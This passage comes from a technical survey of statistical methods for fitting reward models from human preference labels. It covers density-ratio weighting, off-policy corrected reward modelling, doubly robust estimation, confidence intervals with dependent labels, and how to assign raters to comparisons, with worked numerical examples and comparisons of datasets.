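The right side is an average over the training data, with each comparison weighted by the density ratio w(d) = q(d) / p(d). The assumption is needed because ℓ(d) must be the same on both sides. In practice, the developer multiplies each comparison's log-likelihood by its weight and fits the reward model as usual.

Suppose 95% of the platform's comparisons are about coding and 5% about medicine, while users ask about each half the time. A coding comparison then has a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 and a medical one a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. The price is a smaller effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w². Since the weights average 1, this is a share

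1 / E[w²] = 1 / (0.95 · 0.53² + 0.05 · 10²) ≈ 0.19

of the data. If the platform has 10,000 comparisons, a weighted win rate is about as precise as one from 1,900 comparisons with the right mix, because half of the total weight rests on 500 medical labels.

The weights have to account for everything that affects the label and changes after launch. Suppose again that experts gave 90% of the medical labels, but half of the people who ask medical questions after launch are lay people. A medical label from a lay rater then needs a weight of 10 · 0.5/0.1 = 50, and the effective sample size falls to 7% of the number of labels. If the platform doesn't know which raters are experts, it can't compute this weight. Lin and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when the features used to represent a text leave out something that differs between the collected data and the data seen in use.

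Topics are easy to count, but the developer has to estimate the ratio for whole texts. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of comparisons from the data and from use, then weight each comparison by the classifier's odds that it came from use. A perfect classifier would give a medical comparison a 91% chance of coming from use, or odds of 10 to 1. An estimate of 89% would lower the weight to about 8. Lee and Ma (2025) warn in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* that a fit with estimated weights is very sensitive to such errors.

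### When weighting helps

If the reward model is correct and the data cover the comparisons that matter, weighting is unnecessary. The weighted and unweighted fits approach the same reward function as labels accumulate, but the weighted fit converges more slowly. In the 95/5 example, weighting would make the standard error of a parameter shared by both topics about √5.26 ≈ 2.3 times as large. If each topic has its own parameters, weighting has no effect because the fit doesn't depend on the prompt mix.

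Weighting helps when the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the reward model has one weight for technical style, but technical responses win 88% of the time on coding questions and 27% on medical ones. The unweighted fit gives a win probability of 85% and a weight of 1.7. The weighted fit gives a weight of 0.3 and a win probability of 57.5%, which is the true average in use. Both fits are wrong about each topic, but the weighted one is the best this model can do for the new mix. Li and Li (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Covariate-adjusted Bradley-Terry Model with Covariate Shift*, similarly define competitors' strengths as those in the Bradley–Terry model closest to the win probabilities under the target distribution. These strengths therefore have definite values even if no Bradley–Terry model is true.

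Weighting can't correct for types of prompts that are missing from the data. If the data contain no medical comparisons, there are none to upweight, and the weighted fit reflects only coding questions. With five medical comparisons in 10,000, each would get a weight of 1,000 and the effective sample size would be about 20.

A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the 95/5 example become 0.73 and 3.2. The effective sample size rises to 72%, but medicine's share of the total weight falls from half to 19%.

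### Reweighting as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies density ratios to responses. The starting model π₁ generated the responses in the training pairs, but the policy's responses soon change during training. If no reward function in the model class is exactly right, the closest one for the old responses isn't the closest one for the new responses, even with unlimited labels.

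Their method, OCRM, retrains the reward model from time to time on the original comparisons, with the weight

w = [π(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] · [π(y′ | x) / π₁(y′ | x)]

for the current policy π. The prompt's probability cancels because they assume that the prompts don't change. If they do, the developer has to multiply by the density ratio for prompts as well. No new labels are necessary, but the developer has to know the probability with which the original model wrote each response. That is easy for one's own model and hard for a public dataset with responses from many models.

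The procedure alternates between training the policy on the current reward model for about 100,000 samples and refitting the reward model with new weights. After each refit, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy rather than the starting model, because the new reward model should be accurate near that policy.

In the experiments, a larger reward model replaced the human rater. It labelled the comparisons and then measured how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

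| Task and model | Standard RLHF | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no new data, but density ratios can't explain most of them. Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in all of their language-model experiments. In the earlier example of a policy that is 10% more likely to write each of 100 tokens, the true weight of a pair is about 190 million. Raising it to that power reduces it to at most 1.02, so the reweighting barely changes the reward model's training data.

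The ablations are consistent with this. In a single run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from changing the reference. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no consistent trend, which suggests that the size of the weights mattered little.

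The better evidence for reweighting is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, much too small to represent the true reward everywhere. With standard training, the policy improved and then got worse, while three rounds of training with reweighting produced a policy close to the best one. Exact weights are impractical for long texts. The paper's bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it gives no useful guarantee when that weight is 190 million.

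### Two models, one of which may be wrong

A developer could also skip the weights, fit a model ĝ of the win probability and average its predictions over the comparisons in use. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, such a direct method fails through the bias of the model, whereas weighting fails through the variance of the weights. Doubly robust estimation combines them. To estimate a win rate in use, it computes

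E_use[ĝ] + E_data[ŵ · (L − ĝ)],

where L is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The first term is the direct estimate. The second uses the labels to measure how far ĝ is off and carries that correction over to the target distribution.

Write g for the true win probability and w for the true density ratio. The expected error of the estimate is

E_use[ĝ − g] + E_data[ŵ · (g − ĝ)] = E_data[(ŵ − w) · (g − ĝ)],

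because an average in use equals a w-weighted average over the data. If either model is exactly right, the error is zero. Otherwise it is at most the product of the two models' root-mean-square errors.

On the platform, the true win rate of technical responses in use is 57.5%. Suppose ĝ is right about coding but predicts 40% for medicine instead of 27%, and the medical weight is 8 instead of 10. The direct estimate is then 64%, 6.5 points too high. Weighting alone gives 54.8%, 2.7 points too low. The doubly robust estimate is 0.64 + 0.05 · 8 · (0.27 − 0.40) = 58.8%, 1.3 points too high.

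The idea comes from research on missing data and medical treatments. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) uses it to estimate the value of a decision rule from records of another rule's decisions, and *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applies it to language models.

Fitting a reward function this way is particularly simple with the Bradley–Terry loss. If Δ is the reward gap, the loss is log(1 + e^Δ) − L · Δ, which is linear in the label. Lin and colleagues show that for losses of this kind, ĝ only has to predict the label. The developer minimises

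E_use[log(1 + e^Δ) − ĝ · Δ] − E_data[ŵ · Δ · (L − ĝ)].

The first term needs only unlabelled comparisons from use, and a running platform has many of these. Lee and Ma prove a finite-sample bound for the analogous method with squared loss. The excess error is at most four times the product of the two models' errors, plus terms that shrink as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples grow.

### Doubly robust preference estimation

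Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often a new policy π would beat the reference policy π_ref that wrote the responses in the data. Their two fitted models are a preference model ĝ, which predicts the chance that one response beats another, and an estimate π̂_ref of the reference policy. With ŵ(y) = π(y | x) / π̂_ref(y | x), each comparison of y with y′ contributes

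½ [ĝ(π, y) + ĝ(π, y′)] + ½ [ŵ(y) − ŵ(y′)] · [L − ĝ(y, y′)],

where ĝ(π, y) is the predicted chance that a response from π beats y. The minus sign appears because a win for y is a loss for y′, so one label carries information about both.

The preference model doesn't have to be Bradley–Terry, so the method also works when raters disagree. It then estimates the pooled win probability, not average utility.

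Xu and colleagues show that the bias of the estimate is at most of the order of the product of the two models' errors. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling noise, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). With 10,000 comparisons, this means that both errors must be below about 0.1, rather than a single error below 0.01. A neural network can realistically achieve this if the developer knows roughly which model wrote the responses.

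To test this, they generated film reviews with a fine-tuned model, labelled them with a sentiment classifier and estimated the win rate of a second policy, whose true value was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing it with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the model from before fine-tuning. The estimate's error was large when both were wrong and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons, but it became small when either was correct. They also trained policies to maximise the estimated win rate. On Reddit summaries, where the available estimate of the reference policy was inaccurate, these policies beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge.

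Doubly robust estimators still need overlap. The theorems require π/π_ref to stay below a constant, and for long responses it rarely does, so Xu and colleagues cap the ratio in training. Where the policy produces responses that the data lack, the correction term can't correct errors in ĝ. The estimate then depends entirely on ĝ, which may still be accurate for those responses, but we can't check it against labels.

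### Intervals from fitted win probabilities

The same correction lets us compute confidence intervals when a flexible machine-learning model predicts the win probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) does this for rankings of language models. Its second fitted model estimates the probability that a given pair of language models gets a label on a given prompt.

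They use cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with models fitted to the others. Without it, a flexible model could partly memorise the labels, and the residuals L − ĝ would be too small to reveal its errors.

Simulations with 3,000 prompts compared this method with averaging the fitted probabilities directly. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores.

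| Score | Direct average | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 15% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 5% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 5% | 95% |

The direct intervals fail because they treat the fitted probabilities as exact. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, they shrank to almost nothing, although the scores themselves were similar. The corrected intervals require that every pair has a positive chance of being labeled on every kind of prompt, and that whether a pair is labeled is unrelated to the outcome, given the prompt. Frauen and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when some pairs, prompts or groups of raters rarely get labels.

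### The information matrix

For a linear reward fitted by maximum likelihood, the interval comes from the information matrix,

I = E[P(1 − P) · z zᵀ],

where z is the vector of feature differences and P the win probability. If the model is correct and the labels are independent, the estimated weights are approximately normal around the true ones, with covariance I⁻¹/n. A reward gap with feature difference z* then has the standard error √(z*ᵀ I⁻¹ z* / n). An even comparison contributes the most information, since P(1 − P) is largest at one half.

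For example, suppose the technical response wins 88% of 500 medical comparisons of responses that differ only in style. The estimated gap is 2, with a standard error of 1/√(500 · 0.88 · 0.12) ≈ 0.14. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.3, which corresponds to a win probability of 85% to 91%.

With weighted data this formula is wrong, because it treats a comparison with a weight of 10 as ten separate labels. The correct covariance is H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n, with

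H = E[w · P(1 − P) · z zᵀ] and J = E[w² · (L − P)² · z zᵀ].

In the 95/5 example, software that uses H⁻¹/n would report intervals less than half as wide as they should be. The second formula also stays valid when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, if the target is the closest Bradley–Terry model.

### Reward and rater reliability together

Liu, Lu and Sun derive confidence intervals for their reliability model. In this model, a rater with traits c prefers the first response with probability σ(s(c) · η·z), where s(c) = ψ₀(c) + γ·ψ(c). They have to estimate both η and γ.

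The log-likelihood has a single peak in η for fixed γ and in γ for fixed η, but not necessarily in both together. Their algorithm therefore alternates. It takes a gradient step on η, then one on γ with the new η, and repeats. They prove that it converges to the true values, up to an error of order 1/√n, under these conditions:

- The reward and the scale are linear in known, bounded features, and ψ₀ is not zero everywhere.
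- Comparisons and rater traits both vary in every direction.
- The labels' information about η overlaps only weakly with their information about γ.
- The starting values are close to the truth.
- The n labels are independent.

The 95% interval for a reward is

η̂·φ(x, y) ± 1.96 · √(φ(x, y)ᵀ S φ(x, y) / n), with S = (I_ηη − I_ηγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γη)⁻¹,

where the four matrices are blocks of the joint information matrix. Subtracting the second term widens the interval to account for the unknown reliabilities. In simulations with three reward features and two reliability weights, the 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 labels, and about 95% with 600.

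They then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 2,048 features from a language model and 38 traits. To compare two language models, they computed an interval for the reward gap on each of 805 prompts and called the comparison on that prompt a tie if the interval included zero. In one case, the estimated gap was 0.02 and the interval ran from −1.14 to 1.18.

Liu and colleagues' confidence interval for the reward gap between two responses is probably much too wide. They add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different models wrote the responses. But both rewards are computed from the same η̂, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the gap is zᵀ S z / n, where z is the difference between the responses' features, and it is close to zero when those features are similar.

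They also used the intervals to choose pessimistically from up to 128 responses to a prompt, picking the one with the highest lower limit. A separate reward model scored the pessimistic choice higher in 17 of 20 settings, though never by more than about 3%.

### Several labels from one rater or on one prompt

The intervals for the reliability weights, by contrast, seem too narrow. The estimate for raters aged 55 to 64 is 0.283, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289, which implies a standard error of about 0.003. But the 42,306 comparisons come from only 1,500 people, about 28 each. If this age group has 200 people and their true scales have a standard deviation of 0.3, the group's average scale would have a standard error of 0.3/√200 ≈ 0.02 even if we knew each person's scale exactly.

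Labels from one rater are dependent because they share that rater's tastes. If each rater gives m labels and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average label is

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

times what it would be with independent labels. For m = 28 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.7, so the standard error is 1.9 times as large and 42,306 labels are worth about 11,400. Now let the raters form two equal camps that pick technical and plain responses 88% of the time, and let every comparison be between these styles. Then ρ is 0.58 and the labels are worth about 2,500. Asking the same 1,500 people for more would hardly help, because what remains uncertain is how many people belong to each camp.

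Clustering by rater corrects the standard error without a model of the correlation. The developer adds up each rater's contributions to the slope of the log-likelihood, gᵢ = Σ w · (L − P) · z, and replaces J in the covariance formula with the sum of gᵢ gᵢᵀ over raters, divided by n. If a rater keeps deviating from the model in the same direction, the contributions add up and the interval widens. If the deviations are independent, they mostly cancel and the interval hardly changes. Clustering therefore widens the intervals mainly for weights on which raters differ. It doesn't change the estimates, so it can't remove bias from confounding between raters and prompts.

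The method needs many raters. Suppose ten clinicians gave the 500 medical labels in the earlier example, 50 each, with ρ = 0.1. The standard error of the gap rises from 0.14 to 0.33, and the interval runs from about 79% to 93%. Even this interval is optimistic, because ten rater totals are too few to estimate the variance well.

Labels on the same prompt can also be dependent. For example, one response may contain an error that every rater notices but no feature captures. Three labels on that pair then give more information about the pair than one label would, but little more about how people judge such responses in general. A developer who wants conclusions about new prompts should cluster by prompt, and also by rater if the conclusions are meant to cover new raters.

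Liu and colleagues derived their PRISM comparisons from scores, which creates a further dependence. A rater who scores four responses to a prompt produces six comparisons. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, those two comparisons already determine the order of A and C. Clustering by rater also accounts for this dependence, because all six comparisons come from one person.

### Comparisons chosen after seeing earlier labels

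The usual confidence intervals also assume that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier labels. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that in RLHF it often does, as when a developer asks raters to compare the pairs on which the current model is least certain.

In a small example, a platform compares new responses with a standard one, and each new response has a true win rate of 50%. The platform collects one label per response and asks for a second only if the response won. Half of the responses lose the first comparison and get an estimated win rate of 0%. A quarter win and then lose, for 50%, and a quarter win twice, for 100%. The average estimate is 37.5%, below the true 50%. Half of all the labels are still wins, so a single win rate fitted to the pooled data would be right. The separate estimates are biased because a response that loses its first comparison never gets a second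 label that could raise its estimate.

Confidence intervals can be inaccurate even with large samples. The normal approximation requires the average information per label to converge to a fixed value. If chance variation in the early labels affects which comparisons the developer collects later, this average can converge to different values in different runs, and the estimate divided by its standard error may not be normally distributed.

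Policy training creates the same dependence. In on-policy methods, the labels from one round affect the policy that generates the next round's responses. In OCRM, the weights depend on a policy learned from the same labels that the weights are applied to. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues, however, treats that policy as fixed.

In their theory, Frauen and colleagues also assume a fixed rule for choosing which comparisons to label. A developer can meet this assumption by setting the rule after a pilot round, recording the probability of choosing each comparison, and computing the confidence interval only from labels collected after the pilot. The rule can use anything learned in the pilot, as long as it doesn't change afterwards and gives every relevant comparison a nonzero chance of being labelled.

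## Deciding which raters label which comparisons

A developer who has not yet collected labels can make many of the earlier assumptions true by choosing which raters label which comparisons. The developer has to split one labeling budget between revealing disagreement among raters and covering prompts and responses, because labels that reveal disagreement often add little coverage.

### Random assignment and shared comparisons

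The simplest design puts all comparisons in one pool and gives each rater a random draw from it. This rules out confounding, because raters' tastes have no influence on which comparisons they see, and ensures overlap, because every kind of rater can receive every comparison in the pool. *PERSONA* (2024) uses this design for 1,586 simulated raters, drawing 150 prompts for each from a pool of 3,000.

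Random assignment wastes expertise, since clinicians spend half their time on coding questions. As a compromise, the developer can assign questions with unequal but known probabilities. If 80% of the questions clinicians get are medical, the developer can reweight their labels to an even mix, but this reduces the effective sample size to 64% of the number of labels. At 90%, it falls to 36%.

Random assignment also doesn't correct an unrepresentative pool of raters. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and that more than 40% of all participants come from the US and UK. Their own dataset starts from nationally representative surveys, with 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred response, producing about 500,000 comparisons. This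 sample is more representative, but none of the people in it saw the responses. The models also tailored each prompt to the person's demographic profile and answers, so the prompts again depend on the rater.

Under random assignment, two raters may never label the same comparison. A shared block, a small set of comparisons that every rater labels, solves this. Differences between raters' answers within the block can't come from differences between prompts, and the common comparisons help put raters' reliabilities on one scale. However, the repeated labels reduce coverage, because a thousand labels on one comparison provide little information about other prompts.

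MultiPref has some of these benefits because two experts and two crowd workers labelled every comparison. Jha found that the two experts gave different labels, counting ties, on 50.1% of comparisons. Yet the dataset's six language models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels. Jha estimates that the same differences between experts and crowd workers would have a 28% chance of changing the ranking with six models and an 86% chance with ten. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore poor evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter when fitting a reward model to individual comparisons.

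### Responses that differ enough

Raters can't reveal a disagreement about religion or individual freedom if both responses take the same view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. For most prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus survival (economic and physical security).

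People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study answered the same prompts in English and almost always expressed secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores. On average across models, four independent samples from one model included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably make the values more varied.

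Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one response of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely.

To test how this affects preference learning, they had GPT-4o pick the response closer to a given value for prompts from PRISM, then fine-tuned Llama models on these choices. With independently sampled responses, the tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With varied responses from a single model, the tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the models would learn from people. But the judge was the same throughout, so the difference in win rates is good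 evidence that the similarity of the responses prevented learning.

Varied responses can give poor coverage because they may be unlike anything the trained policy would write. Prompting for different values can also change tone and length, and the labels then can't separate the effects of values, tone and length. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. In the opening turn of each conversation, they combined three varied responses with one ordinary Llama response, which links the varied responses to a typical one in the comparison graph.

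### Three ways to spend 10,000 labels

Suppose the platform can afford 10,000 labels and assigns comparisons at random. It could recruit 10,000 raters for one label each, or 1,000 raters for ten different comparisons each. Or it could have 1,000 raters each label five shared comparisons, relabel two of them a few weeks later, and label three new ones from the pool.

| Target | 10,000 raters, one label each | 1,000 raters, ten different comparisons | 1,000 raters, shared block and repeats |
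|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled win rate | Standard error 0.5 points | Standard error 0.7 points | Standard error 1.0 points |
| Pooled reward with 4,096 weights | Yes, but imprecisely | Yes, but imprecisely | No |
| Which preferences go together | No | Only through shared features | Yes, for the shared comparisons |
| Lasting disagreement about a comparison | No | No | Yes, for the two repeated comparisons |
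| Average utility | Only its sign, if disagreement is symmetric | If a rater's reward gap is the same in similar comparisons | If a rater's reward gap is the same in similar comparisons |
| One rater's reward | No | Roughly, if it has few dimensions | Roughly, if it has few dimensions |

The win rates in the first row are for technical against plain responses across the whole pool, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one rater's labels. The calculation for the last design uses only the 3,000 labels on new comparisons. If raters instead form two firm camps, the correlation is 0.58, and the two designs with 1,000 raters have nearly equal standard errors of 1.25 and 1.34 points. The extra new comparisons then add little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many raters belong to each camp.

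The shared block is a bigger drawback when there are many features. The third design has only 3,005 distinct comparisons, too few to determine 4,096 weights. But it estimates the lasting disagreement V on each of the two repeated comparisons to within about 0.05, if the second answers are independent of the first.

Two labels on the same comparison still aren't enough to estimate average utility. In the earlier 70/30 example, the estimate of Aiyer and Shao has the wrong sign with fewer than five repeats. Ten different comparisons can replace ten repeats if each rater's gap between technical and plain responses is the same in every comparison. The expected estimate is then −0.13, with a standard error of 0.06, which has the right sign but is far too small in magnitude compared with the true average of −0.5.

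Any of the designs could also let raters abstain, and could ask them for the two absolute judgments that Fang and colleagues use to fix the scale of a Gaussian reward model.

Recruiting and training raters can cost more than paying them to label. Zhang and colleagues paid raters at least $28 an hour and trained all of them. At $28 an hour, 10,000 one-minute labels cost about $4,700, while half an hour of training per rater costs $14,000 for 1,000 raters and $140,000 for 10,000. The platform should probably choose one of the designs with 1,000 raters, unless its raters are unpaid users who need no training. If it plans to personalise, omitting repeats entirely would be hard to justify.

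### D-optimal design

Randomly drawn comparisons often repeat information already in the data. Optimal design instead chooses comparisons by how much they would improve the estimate. For a linear reward with weights η, let H be the earlier information matrix, summed over labels rather than averaged, so that each label adds P(1 − P) · z zᵀ. The volume of the confidence region for η is proportional to 1/√det(H), so a D-optimal design minimises this volume by maximising det(H).

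In the earlier dataset, 990 comparisons vary only jargon and 10 vary only tables. If the responses are evenly matched, the diagonal entries of H are 247.5 and 2.5. Splitting the comparisons equally would make both entries 125 and shrink the confidence region to about a fifth of its size.

To choose the next comparison, the developer can use the identity

det(H + a z zᵀ) = det(H) · (1 + a · zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with a = P(1 − P).

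Another comparison about jargon would raise the determinant by 0.1%, and another about tables would raise it by 10%. The factor zᵀ H⁻¹ z is large for directions that the data cover poorly, while P(1 − P) is small for comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain.

The criterion treats all directions alike, including ones that don't matter to users. If tables rarely appear in use, half the labels would go to estimating a weight that has little effect. A developer who knows the target distribution could instead minimise the average error in the reward gaps expected under that distribution.

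### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also choose who gives each label. They assume that all raters share one reward but differ in reliability by topic. With P = σ(β · η·z), as in the earlier reliability model, a label from a rater with reliability β on the topic adds β² · P(1 − P) · z zᵀ to H. Their algorithm has four steps:

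1. Collect a small, varied set of labels and fit η.
2. For every available pair of a comparison and a rater, compute β² · P(1 − P) · zᵀ H⁻¹ z from the current fit.
3. Ask the rater in the highest-scoring pair to label that comparison.
4. Refit η, update H and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

To save time, a batch version collects labels for the top 50 or 100 pairs before refitting.

A less reliable rater can be more informative than a more reliable one. When the reward gap is 1, the factor β² · P(1 − P) is 0.20 for a rater with β = 1, 0.44 for one with β = 2.4 and 0.17 for one with β = 5. The rater with β = 5 almost always picks the better response, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. When the gap is 0.2, the factor is 4.9 for this rater and 0.25 for the rater with β = 1. Highly reliable raters are therefore most useful on close comparisons.

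Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, their estimator reaches the precision of the D-optimal design. Choosing only the comparisons or only the raters can't give higher precision by the D-optimality criterion. They tested the method in a simulation with five reward weights, 20 raters and 1,000 labels, and on PRISM with a budget of 5,000 labels. For PRISM, they used each fitted reward model to choose among the two to four responses to each prompt, then averaged the human scores of the chosen responses.

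| What the algorithm chooses | Simulation, error in the weights | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Raters only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing raters and comparisons together clearly did better in the simulation, although guessing zero for every weight would have given an error of only 1.12. On PRISM, choosing them together beat random selection by 0.5 to 1 point on a 100-point scale, and choosing only the comparisons did worse than random selection.

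The algorithm also requires every β in advance. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, then estimated a reliability for each combination from preference labels. They fixed the scale by setting every group's reliability on one topic to 1, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. Setting only one group's reliability to 1 would have been a harmless convention, provided the groups' labels are linked.

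### Efficient designs can remove overlap

A design that is efficient for one shared reward can make differences between raters impossible to study. Suppose that on medical questions with a reward gap of 1, clinicians have β = 2 and lay raters have β = 0.5. A clinician's label is then about seven times as informative, so such a design gives all of these questions to clinicians. If programmers have the same advantage on coding, they get all the coding questions, and the lay raters, who make up half the platform's raters, label nothing.

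This would be fine if everyone wanted the same responses, but if lay people want something else, the data no longer contain the labels that could show it. The problem can also reinforce itself. A minority that consistently disagrees with the majority gets a low estimated reliability, so the algorithm stops assigning comparisons to its members and collects no new labels from them that could correct the mistake.

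The optimal design depends on the model. If experts and lay raters have separate rewards with d weights each, the determinant is proportional to n₁^d · n₂^d, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labels from the two groups. For a fixed total number of labels, it is largest when both groups give the same number, however reliable they are. Small groups may need this equal share in practice. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained policies on PRISM and Community Alignment and found that education groups with few comparisons tended to have smaller preference margins, meaning the policy favoured their chosen responses less strongly.

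A developer who is unsure whether rewards differ can assign 80% of the labels by the efficient design and 20% at random. The information matrix is then at least 0.8 times that of the efficient design alone, so no standard error for the shared reward rises by more than 12%. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the developer can use the 2,000 randomly assigned ones to check whether groups disagree, which would mean that the model behind the efficient design is wrong.

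### What existing datasets allow

Public datasets differ widely in how they distribute labels. The newest in the table comes from *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) and contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of six interactive stories. Players usually chose the next event from four options, which a language model had written in advance and filtered for similarity.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Labels per comparison | Labels per rater |
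|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | The raters | 1 | Under 3 on average |
| PRISM | The raters | 1 | Median 19 |
| MultiPref | Not the raters | 4 | About 184 on average |
| HelpSteer2 | ChatGPT users | 3–5 | Unknown, as the release has no rater identities |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot users | 3–5, with 3 kept | About 19 on average, counting kept labels |
| Community Alignment | The developers for some opening prompts, the raters for later turns | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Median 67 |
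| Rushes | A language model | Many at the start of a story, fewer later | 5.4 on average |

The early Arena release is useful for pooled win rates on the prompts users choose to write, but it has too little information about each rater to separate rater types. PRISM has more labels per rater and detailed profiles, but no comparison is labeled by more than one rater.

MultiPref is better suited to studying disagreement. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, and that 26% of its labels are ties when very long texts are excluded. The HelpSteer datasets also have several labels per comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of HelpSteer2's comparisons, raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer3-Preference is less useful because its developers filtered out much of the disagreement.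 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering partly explains its agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

Community Alignment comes closest to the design with a shared block. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 identifiable raters, and each label is a choice among four responses, which can reveal rater types that pairwise choices can't. Ten labels estimate the win rate on a single pair only to within about 30 percentage points, so the shared prompts are more useful for measuring disagreement in general than disagreement on any one question.

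Rushes has shared options too, but only the opening decision of each story is the same for everyone. After that, players' earlier choices determine what they see, so their tastes affect which comparisons they label. The data also contain little information about each player. A model that used players' past choices predicted the next one correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with 36.4% for always guessing the most popular option and 34.2% for GPT-5 with the player's history.

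None of these datasets appears to include planned repeats by the same rater. If 500 Community Alignment raters each answered ten of the shared prompts again after a few weeks, the 5,000 new labels would increase the dataset by only 2% and would help show how much of the disagreement between raters lasts.
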